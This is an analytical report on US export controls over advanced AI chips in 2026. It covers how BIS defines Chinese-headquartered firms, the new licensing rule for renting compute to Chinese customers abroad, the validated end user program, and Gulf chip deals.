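Days before the Affiliates Rule's suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return until January 10, 2027. The rule is not in force as of early December 2026, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China truce.

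Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on November 9 China's commerce ministry also announced a two-month extension, during which 16 US organizations will remain exempt from a ban on receiving Chinese dual-use goods. Exporters still have to apply for a license to supply them. Both governments can thus bring back their restrictions on each other's companies, and a supplier signing a contract for 2027 has to allow for that.

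### Companies that are hard to place

The headquarters test is simple to apply to a subsidiary with one parent in Shenzhen, but much harder to apply to a company that moves. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, asked BIS what "headquartered" meant. Its *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) proposed two possible readings: an objective test such as the place of incorporation, or a broader test that weighs several connections to a country. BIS's guidance of May 2026 uses the word without defining it.

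BIS probably decides whether a company is Chinese by looking at where people run it, not where it is incorporated. Under that test, a Shenzhen AI company that creates a new parent in Singapore but leaves its managers and engineers where they are would still be Chinese. A test based on incorporation would make no sense because it would exempt China's largest technology groups, including Alibaba and Tencent, whose parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

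US courts have faced a similar problem when deciding whether a case belongs in federal or state court. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court located a company's principal place of business where its top officers direct its activities. It added that a mail drop or a bare office with a computer would not count. BIS does not have to follow this definition, but doing so would give a sensible result for the Shenzhen company. If the senior managers really moved to Singapore and made their decisions there, the case for calling the company Chinese would be much weaker.

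The uncertainty about what counts as a headquarters also affects the exemption for US-headquartered companies in the November 2026 rule. If incorporation alone determined headquarters, a Malaysian data center operator could create a parent company in Delaware and avoid the new license requirement for Malaysia. The same definition would make it easy for Chinese companies to stop being classified as Chinese.

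Suppose the founder of the Shenzhen company resigns, moves to Singapore and starts a new company with local investors. The headquarters test applies to the company, so the founder's Chinese citizenship does not matter by itself. A broad test might still place the new company's headquarters in China if the founder's old colleagues do most of its work from Shenzhen. China can also claim authority over technology the founder developed there, as it did with Manus.

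Even if the founder's company escaped the headquarters test, it would still face the November 2026 license requirement for Singapore. The company would gain more from the move in a country such as Ireland, which is not subject to a general US license requirement for AI chips.

A Chinese company that buys 30 percent of an Irish data center operator does not normally become its parent, so the headquarters test would not apply. The Affiliates Rule, if it were in force, would not apply either unless other listed shareholders brought the total to 50 percent. The Chinese company might still be the largest shareholder and choose the chief executive.

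The rule is harder to apply to an equal joint venture. Baker McKenzie notes that lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company". The 2026 guidance did not settle this, though it used the plural at one point. If each half-owner counts as a parent, a venture between a Chinese group and an Emirati group needs a licensed supplier. If only a controlling company can be a parent, whether the venture needs one may depend on which group has the casting vote.

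The same problem arises if a Chinese group buys half of the Singapore company that owns the hypothetical data center in Malaysia. If the group is on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would clearly cover the Singapore company once the rule is back in force. If the group is not listed, the result depends on what "ultimate parent" means. A supplier would clearly have to reconsider its next delivery. It is less clear that the share purchase itself is a transfer that needs a license for the chips already on site, because they stay with the same company and do not move.

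### Headquarters, ownership or control

A state could instead ask who controls a company, meaning who can decide what it does. BIS already does this for laboratories that test chips bound for China. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. These conditions are stricter than the headquarters test for a company buying chips abroad.

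Control is closest to what worries the US government, because a shareholder who can direct a company can also decide how its computers are used. But one company can control another without owning any of its shares, and a count of shares would miss that relationship. For example, many Chinese internet groups use contracts to run companies in China whose shares belong to Chinese individuals, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industries.

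The drawback is that even insiders can disagree about who controls a company. In 2025, a majority of the board of Pirelli, the Italian tire maker, declared that the Chinese state-owned group Sinochem no longer controlled the company, though it held 37 percent of it. Sinochem's representatives voted against the statement. A chip distributor with a few days to approve an order would have little chance of resolving such a dispute, and two distributors could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer.

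Ownership is easier to check, and everyone with the same records will reach the same answer. However, shareholders can see exactly how to avoid a 50 percent limit. A blacklisted company that owns 50 percent of another company can sell one percent to a friendly investor and keep its influence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that the Affiliates Rule does not cover companies that blacklisted parties control with less than half of the shares, but that BIS treats some of these connections as warning signs. The rule also depends on the blacklists, so it would not restrict the subsidiary of a Chinese AI company that BIS had never listed.

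The headquarters test is useful in an industry where new firms appear quickly, because it doesn't require a list of every company. But it treats companies from the same country alike, which is a weakness. It covers Volvo's Swedish engineers but may miss a Singapore company that quietly takes instructions from a Chinese minority shareholder. Sellers must also trace ownership to find the ultimate parent, so the test saves them less work than its wording suggests. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to identify their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, meaning the people or companies behind any intermediate holding companies.

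BIS's November 2026 rule moves toward combining the tests. Its license requirement for data centers still uses the headquarters test, but BIS also requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. An Irish customer with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder would not automatically count as Chinese, but the seller would have to find out what power that shareholder has over the customer.

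## Can a state control computing power that is rented abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a license to own advanced AI chips in Malaysia could generally still rent them from a local operator without breaking US law. The United States now controls large rentals indirectly, by requiring a license to supply the chips or to use them for such rentals, though the rental contract itself still needs no US license.

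### Why renting did not count as exporting

A customer who rents computing power need not receive any goods, software or technology from the operator, so the operator arguably exports nothing.

BIS took this view in a 2009 advisory opinion, a reply to a company's question about how the rules apply to its business. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes BIS as writing that the provider of computing capacity "would not be the 'exporter'" of data that a customer produces with it. If a customer uses a cloud company's servers to design a controlled machine part and downloads the drawings in another country, the customer may need a license for the drawings, but the cloud company does not.

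BIS extended this reasoning twice. In 2011 it told cloud companies that they did not need deemed export licenses for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that letting people run a program online is not an export of the program if they never download it. According to Latham & Watkins, the 2014 opinion allowed online software companies to grow quickly without treating every customer session as a possible export.

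The three opinions dealt with particular facts and were not meant as a full set of rules for cloud computing. They became much more important after BIS restricted shipments of AI chips to China in October 2022, because under them, data centers outside China could still rent those chips to Chinese companies.

BIS did have one way to limit such rentals. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that it could have written conditions on remote access into its chip export licenses, though it had not historically done so. These conditions would still have left large gaps, because most shipments to Malaysia needed no license before November 2026.

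### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

Most of the public evidence is about individual deals. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. The next month Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

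Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

These reports show that the largest Chinese companies relied on rented chips for some of their most important work and that single contracts could be very large, but they do not provide a total for Chinese companies as a group. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, at roughly 36,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) each, come to about 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold that BIS later adopted.

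It was also legal for Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States, though less is known about this. Tan thinks it probably happens, but that most prefer to rent in third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to let BIS license remote access. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had sponsored a companion bill in December 2025.

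The Senate has not passed either version. The bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026, and in mid-November ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) still described it as having passed only the House. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers approve it before then.

The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from a different location than the item. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy. The definition covers deliberate, reckless and negligent access.

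Passing the bill would not stop any rental until BIS wrote rules on which items, users and uses need a license. Those rules could cover much more than AI chips, because the bill applies to any item subject to the EAR. That could include a program running on a server in Ohio. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises cloud companies and data center operators to expect closer checks on foreign users, especially those with possible ties to China.

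### How section 744.24 works

BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. In November 2026 it published a rule that added section 744.24 to the EAR, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

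The section requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test for D:5 countries and Macau.

BIS still does not treat remote access to computing power as an export. When a Chinese lab logs in to a server in Malaysia, neither the lab nor the server's operator exports anything. BIS regulates the delivery of the chip to the operator, or a later change in how the operator uses it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed its earlier position without completely reversing it.

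This approach lets BIS use powers it already has over chips, but leaves a gap. A US company that buys chips from another US company and installs them in Texas has not exported, reexported or transferred anything abroad, so Section 744.24 does not restrict it from renting them to a Chinese lab. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to control such rentals. Tan warned before the rule came out that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

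The section covers the main AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out separately sold high-bandwidth memory, a component that feeds data to AI chips. A company cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid the section.

Operators of every nationality need the license. The exemption for companies with US headquarters applies to the separate requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, not to section 744.24. A US cloud company that plans to serve a large Chinese customer from Malaysia therefore faces the same requirement as a Singapore company with the same plan. In the first case the United States is regulating its own firm abroad, while in the second it is regulating a third country's firm in order to limit a Chinese one.

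BIS will review license applications to rent chips to Chinese companies case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of Chinese companies that want to own them. A Chinese group's Irish subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy H200s, but an Irish operator that wants to rent the same chips to the group does not. BIS may consider renting less risky because the operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer's access.

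### What the supplier has to know

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. A server maker clearly needs a license if it has seen a data center's business plan that lists a Chinese AI lab as the main tenant, but it doesn't need one if the plan lists only Malaysian banks and it has no reason to doubt the plan.

A chip maker cannot protect itself by refusing to learn what a buyer plans to do with its chips. BIS also expects suppliers and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, the data center operator has to find out who is renting the computing power, because the chip supplier may never deal with those customers.

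Tan describes several ways a tenant can make such control difficult. The tenant can rent through a shell company that conceals its owners, or use a virtual private network to hide where it is logging in from. An operator that asks careful questions but receives forged answers may lack the knowledge the rule requires.

### Counting the chips

A data center provides a significant amount of computing power if covered customers have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The threshold measures capacity, not work done, so renting the same chips for a year counts the same as renting them for a day.

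The table shows how much current Nvidia equipment it takes to pass the threshold. The figures for the two Blackwell chips are rounded.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed | Equivalent equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers with 8 chips each |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers with 8 chips each |
| B300, as sold in 72-chip racks | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

Three racks would fit in a small room. The number will also keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

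BIS had used a higher figure less than two years earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained a license exception for small amounts of computing power, up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H200s. The comparison is not exact, because the exception covered chips that a recipient would own, and the rule now in force covers customers BIS is more worried about.

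The operator must also add up chips across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 400 H200s in each of an operator's two buildings in Johor. The chips in each building provide about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the buildings are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a license.

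Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve covered customers from the rest. A Chinese lab could also split its work among unrelated operators, each of which rents out less than the threshold. Training one model across several operators is slower and more complicated, but each operator may be unable to tell that it is happening.

BIS's introduction to the rule also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers together, because it refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H200s each would together have 14.2 million TPP, though none would come close to the threshold alone. A cautious operator will add up the computing power of all its covered customers.

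### Is 12 million TPP enough to train a leading model?

With 757 H200s, a Chinese company could rent just under the threshold without the operator needing a license under section 744.24. Published training figures give an idea of what the company could do with them:

- DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about two months to train its V3 model of December 2024. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H200, so 757 H200s would need about five months.
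- Meta reported 30.8 million hours of chip time, on up to 16,000 H100s, for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model of July 2024. The H100 also calculates as fast as the H200. The smaller cluster would need more than four and a half years.
- The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If 757 H200s do 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of their top speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need about 50 years.

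These comparisons are rough, partly because the H200 has more memory than the older chips. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the experiments before the final training run.

The threshold is therefore far too low to single out the largest training runs. Tan had suggested that BIS examine only clusters big enough to train frontier models, which would have required a much higher threshold. BIS may have chosen a lower one because it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. Adapting an existing model, or offering it to a modest number of users, takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

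But a rental below the threshold can still be harmful by BIS's own standard. V3 competed with leading US models on many tests when it was released, and a company willing to wait could repeat V3's final training run without the operator needing a license under this section.

### The exception for recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. It said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which need large numbers of chips for such systems.

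The same companies also develop some of China's best language models, and the same chips can do both jobs, so an operator relying on the exception has to know what its customer is running. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. An operator could instead ask for a written promise and check it against signs such as how the chips communicate, but the customer could switch to training a language model after the check.

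### When the rule took effect

According to its text, the BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published in the Federal Register. ABC News also reported that it had taken effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days.

The 90 days are for data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered customers before that date. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". As BIS has worded it, applying by then is not enough, so an operator also depends on how quickly BIS decides.

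This extra time covers existing services, not new chips. A supplier that knowingly shipped more chips for the same Chinese customer on November 20 already needed a license. A separate provision gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS may then change the rule. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the comments.

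### Chips that are already installed

An operator that bought its chips years ago can still need a license, because a new end use counts as an in-country transfer. For example, if an operator in Malaysia that has served only local banks decides to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese lab, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a license before the new service begins. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

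The legal position is less clear if the Chinese lab was already renting the chips before the rule. The chips do not move and their use does not change, so it is hard to identify a new transfer that needs a license. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with future restrictions instead of calling the continued service a violation. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but much less so for one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

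In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of past data center projects that gave covered customers remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable" and advises operators to assess their enforcement risk. If the earlier projects already needed licenses, BIS could penalize companies for contracts they had good reason to think were legal.

For ordinary rentals, the operators seem to have the better argument. BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that they were not exporting. Wiley's lawyers write that US controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule, and Latham & Watkins took much the same view in March 2026. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate bill, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for them. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already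 cover these rentals.

BIS would have a stronger case against an operator that bought chips specifically for one Chinese customer. BIS describes the older headquarters test as covering chips supplied "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country. If an operator bought 2,000 chips at a Chinese lab's request and reserved them for the lab for most of their working life, BIS could argue that the lab was the real recipient. This argument would be stronger against the five-to-seven-year contracts that Tan describes than against hourly rentals.

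Suppose the Chinese lab rents 2,000 H200s, or about 31.7 million TPP, in the hypothetical Malaysian data center. The Singapore owner has to apply to BIS for a license, even though it already owns the machines and they are in Malaysia. If the lab was already using them before November 19, the owner has until February 17 to obtain the license. If the lab signed its lease later, the owner needs the license before giving the lab access.

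### The arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese lab from buying a chip if the lab can train the same model on the same chip in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. BIS says advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and a model trained in Malaysia is as useful for these purposes as one trained in Shanghai.

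Supporters also argue that rented US chips help Chinese developers catch up with US competitors that have spent billions of dollars on their models. Nvidia replies that broad access to US computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on US technology. Both effects are plausible, because a company that rents Nvidia chips gets used to Nvidia's software and also gets a better model to sell.

Some critics doubt that the problem is large enough to justify controls. Tan reports the view that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt frontier models but far too few to train new ones. They were too few to train the largest US models, but they had more than twice the computing power that DeepSeek used for V3. Tencent's contract was more than six times as large as INF Tech's.

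Another common objection is the burden of compliance. Checking customers costs money, and Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips. The threshold limits the checks to fairly large customers. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 758 H200s for a year costs about $20 million, and it is reasonable to expect an operator to investigate a customer that spends that much. The burden is harder to justify for an operator with dozens of small Chinese customers, if BIS counts their rentals together toward the threshold.

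Operators might also avoid the checks by buying Chinese chips. This is unlikely on a large scale soon, because China has too few advanced AI chips to export many. It becomes more likely as Chinese production grows, and a data center that has switched to Chinese chips would have little reason to obey BIS about anything else.

The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hold back AI development in the United States. That criticism applies more to the Remote Access Security Act than to section 744.24, which does not restrict rentals from data centers on US soil. The costs to US companies come mainly from lost chip sales and customers lost at their foreign sites.

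Banning Chinese labs from renting from US cloud providers may also deprive US intelligence agencies of information. The agencies can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from these providers, so a Chinese lab that rents from one may reveal what it is working on. This is a good reason to hesitate before imposing such a ban, but a weaker objection to controlling a Singapore company's data center in Malaysia, where US agencies have less legal access. If that control pushes some Chinese customers toward data centers in the United States, the agencies might learn more.

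Tan warns more generally that timing matters, because the United States could threaten to restrict remote access in negotiations with China but could carry out the threat only once, and China might respond by limiting rare earth exports again. BIS has now carried out much of the threat, though it can still tighten or loosen the control by changing the threshold or how it decides on licenses.

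## What conditions does the United States attach to data centers and AI models abroad?

An operator abroad that wants thousands of new AI chips every year needs US permission to get them. BIS can ask for a lot in return, including inspections and customer checks that it has no power to impose on a foreign company directly. Since 2024 the US government has tried several ways of using this leverage. It first offered to approve trustworthy data centers in advance, then negotiated with individual governments, and now lets US companies build in some countries with few conditions.

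### Approving a data center in advance

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company or facility that BIS has vetted and that can receive listed items without a separate license for each shipment. BIS created the program in 2007, and for years it served factories and laboratories in China and India. In October 2024 BIS opened it to data centers, and the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the terms.

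A data center could apply if it was in a country where the strongest AI chips needed a license, unless that country was in Group D:5. Eligible locations included the Gulf states, Central Asia and Vietnam. Chips sent to Malaysia did not yet need a license, so an operator there had no reason to apply. An approved data center could receive almost anything on the Commerce Control List that it needed to operate, but not military goods or items that BIS controls for missile or crime control reasons.

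The applicant had to tell BIS a great deal about its business, including:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented this;
- its dealings with organizations on US blacklists;
- its guards, monitoring and cybersecurity, and who could enter the building or log in to the machines;
- how much computing power each end use required;
- its network suppliers, and how it kept banned vendors out of its supply chain.

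The customer list is probably the hardest of these to hand over. A cloud company's customers may include foreign ministries, banks and competitors of US companies, and some would not want four US government departments to see their names.

Those departments are Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, which decide on applications together in the End-User Review Committee. They also wanted assurances from the host government that the data center would use the technology safely. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) said only that an approval "may include" such assurances. The rule, published two days later, said more firmly that the applicant's government "will need to engage" with the Commerce and State Departments.

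The assurances matter because BIS cannot inspect a data center abroad if the host government refuses. To be approved under the program, the operator had to agree to on-site reviews, and the host government would already have discussed the arrangement with the U.S. government.

BIS also gave examples of conditions it might include in an approval letter. One would bar people working for companies on the Entity List from using the data center's systems. Another would bar the operator from supplying computing power above a set threshold to countries or companies of concern. Two years before section 744.24, BIS was therefore prepared to limit how much computing power Chinese companies could rent, though only from operators that had chosen to apply.

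After approval, the operator had to report twice a year on its chips, their use, and its customers. It could move chips between its own approved sites but needed separate authorization to transfer them to another company in the same country.

BIS could also end an approval. The committee must vote unanimously to admit a company, but a majority can remove one. Because BIS names validated end users in the EAR, the company's suppliers and customers would learn that it had lost its status.

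### Universal and national status

In January 2025 BIS made the VEU program part of the AI Diffusion Rule, its plan to license AI chips worldwide. Under the rule's official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies from the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could mostly receive chips in those countries under a license exception. BIS kept its strict rules for D:5 countries and Macau. All other countries, including Malaysia, India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, received a quota.

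BIS wanted the largest clusters for training AI models to be in countries with a low risk of theft or diversion. It also acknowledged that US developers might need to build some large clusters abroad and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that US companies would not. It intended the quotas to allow for both.

A White House fact sheet put a country's quota at about 50,000 advanced chips for the three years through 2027. Small orders did not count toward the quota. A company that wanted more chips could apply for validated status, which BIS now divided into two types.

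**Universal status** was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. According to a government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a company could use this single authorization to build data centers anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau.

**National status** was for companies from a much wider group of countries, again excluding D:5 countries and Macau. It covered data centers in a particular country, and the White House put the limit at about 320,000 advanced chips per company there by the end of 2027.

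According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for an ordinary licensed company counted against the host country's quota, but chips for a validated company did not. This gave host governments a reason to encourage local operators to apply for validation, since each approval would leave more of the quota for everyone else.

The company that owned the chips had to apply, even if another company owned or guarded the building. BIS could demand written assurances from the other companies involved. Applicants also had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The baseline security obligations were to start on January 15, 2026, according to a summary on JD Supra.

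Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its computing power:

- no more than 25 percent of its worldwide total could be outside the United States and the 18 partners;
- no more than 7 percent could be in any one of those other countries;
- a US company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

A US cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100 chips would have had to keep the equivalent of 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the partner countries, with at most 70,000 in Malaysia. Once it reached the Malaysian limit, it could have supplied a customer there with 7,000 more only by increasing its worldwide total to 1.1 million.

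These limits were an unusually direct attempt by the United States to tell its own companies where to build. Most of its other AI chip rules depend on who will receive a chip or how they will use it. A US company with a secure site in Malaysia, no Chinese customers and a perfect compliance record would still have had to stop building there once it reached the 7 percent limit.

BIS restricted even trustworthy companies because cheap electricity and generous subsidies could draw much of the AI industry to a few foreign countries, whose governments would then have power over the United States. But the limits also gave those governments a reason to look for chips elsewhere. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) calls the plan an unworkable system of global rationing. The article is written for investors and presents Nvidia as a stock idea, but several US allies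 also objected to their place in the plan.

No company ever had to comply with the limits. Two days before most of the requirements would have started, the Trump administration promised not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### What is left of the program

When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it removed the country quotas and the license exceptions for partner countries and small orders. It is less clear whether the original data center program of October 2024 survived. Gayed lists the whole "Data Center VEU framework" among the deletions, but elsewhere lists only its caps. If BIS deleted only the 2025 additions, an operator could in theory still apply under the 2024 terms.

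The answer makes little practical difference, because BIS does not appear to have approved any data centers. It would have had to list approved sites in the EAR, and the published list has consisted of older VEUs in China and India. An applicant in 2024 had little more than three months before BIS rewrote the program, and then four more before the new administration abandoned the rewritten version. Few operators could have prepared the security plans and involved their governments in that time.

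Morrison Foerster explains that BIS's November rule restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so data centers in the Gulf still need licensed suppliers. These data centers now have to get their chips through ordinary licenses, which in the largest cases have followed agreements between governments.

### Licenses and agreements in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and large state investment funds, and both want to become major suppliers of computing power. They also do a lot of business with China. The main companies are G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns.

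Some of the conditions for G42 came from a private investment. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, the two signed a security agreement they had negotiated with the US and UAE governments. G42 had already said it was removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments. The US government got much of what a validated end-user (VEU) approval would later require, and Microsoft, a US company working directly with G42, had its own reasons to check compliance.

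The deals grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited the region. The US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, comparable to the output of several large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies building there. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the UAE to about 50,000 chips over three years, not counting those for validated companies.

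According to the White House, the UAE promised in return to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The regulatory promise resembles the host assurances in the VEU program. The investment promise has little to do with security, because building data centers in the United States does not make chips in the UAE harder to steal.

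Companies still needed licenses after governments reached an agreement, and the licenses came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licenses in September for chips with the computing power of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At 60,000 TPP per chip, each company could receive about 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the amount that a data center can rent to Chinese customers without triggering section 744.24.

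Approving exports in batches lets BIS check what happened to the first 35,000 chips before it allows the next order, and a company that wants more chips has a strong incentive to cooperate. The VEU program would have given an approved company more freedom, and BIS would have relied on reports and visits to detect problems.

Negotiated licenses are harder for outsiders to judge than a published program. The 2024 rule listed the information every applicant had to provide and the factors the committee would consider. The governments have published few of the terms for G42 and Humain, so other operators don't know how often US officials may visit or which customers are prohibited. Negotiation also suits rich countries better. A company in Kazakhstan could, in principle, have met the VEU program's security standards, but the Kazakh government cannot offer to finance a data center in Texas for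 each one built in Kazakhstan.

### The exclusion for US companies in five countries

The November 2026 rule excludes US companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil from its new license requirement for advanced AI chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects the rule to bring significantly more scrutiny of sales to "third-party" data centers. The exclusion spares a US cloud company's own sites much of that scrutiny.

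According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion applies only if the qualifying US company receives the chips as the "ultimate consignee" or is their end user. If a US cloud company rents a hall from a Malaysian landlord and fills it with its own servers, the supply can qualify, because the landlord provides only space, power and cooling. If the landlord buys the servers itself to rent out to Malaysian businesses, its supplier needs a license.

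In return, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report to BIS. Gayed writes that section 743.10 requires these reports monthly, but his article describes December 1, 2026 both as the start of the first monthly cycle and as the first deadline. A US company that takes delivery in Singapore and later moves its servers to Johor would be a reexporter, so it would probably have to file the report itself.

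Reporting is the only condition that Morrison Foerster mentions in its summary of the exclusion. A US cloud company planning a site in Malaysia is therefore much freer than it would have been under universal status:

| | Universal status, January 2025 | Exclusion, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the first shipment | Yes, after a review by several departments | No |
| Limit on the site's size | 7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power | None |
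| Computing power to keep in the United States | At least half | No minimum |
| Security | Detailed standards, including FedRAMP High | No separate standard |
| Large Chinese customers | Limits as a condition of status | License under section 744.24 |

The company still has to follow the other export rules. It cannot knowingly supply a blacklisted company, and it must remain American-owned for the exclusion to apply to its next delivery. But it can choose its own prices, non-Chinese customers and construction plans, and it can move nearly all of its new computing power to Johor.

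The exclusion also changes who is likely to own computing power in these five countries. Suppose a Malaysian company and a US company compete for a contract with a Malaysian bank. The US company can order its chips today, while the Malaysian company has to wait for a license it may not get. The Malaysian company may rent property to the US company instead. Malaysia would still get construction work and taxes, but US companies would own the most valuable equipment.

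When it announced the rule, BIS said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The exclusion helps with that aim. It can also be defended on security grounds, because US courts can reach a US company more easily than a small operator with no US assets, which makes diversion riskier for the US company. However, BIS cannot tell from a company's US ownership who is renting its chips. A US company can still legally rent fairly large numbers of them to Chinese customers, and the 2024 program would have required it to list those customers.

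The exclusion does not cover the Gulf, so a US cloud company that can order chips for Johor without a license still needs one for Abu Dhabi, despite the UAE's close political relationship with Washington.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and the value of an approval

The older part of the VEU program shows what can happen to a company that relies on a US approval. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory chip makers, have factories in China that depend on US equipment. Samsung makes roughly a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has major plants in Wuxi and Dalian. When BIS restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it gave both companies a one-year authorization. In October 2023 it extended their VEU status to cover the equipment they needed, with no expiry date.

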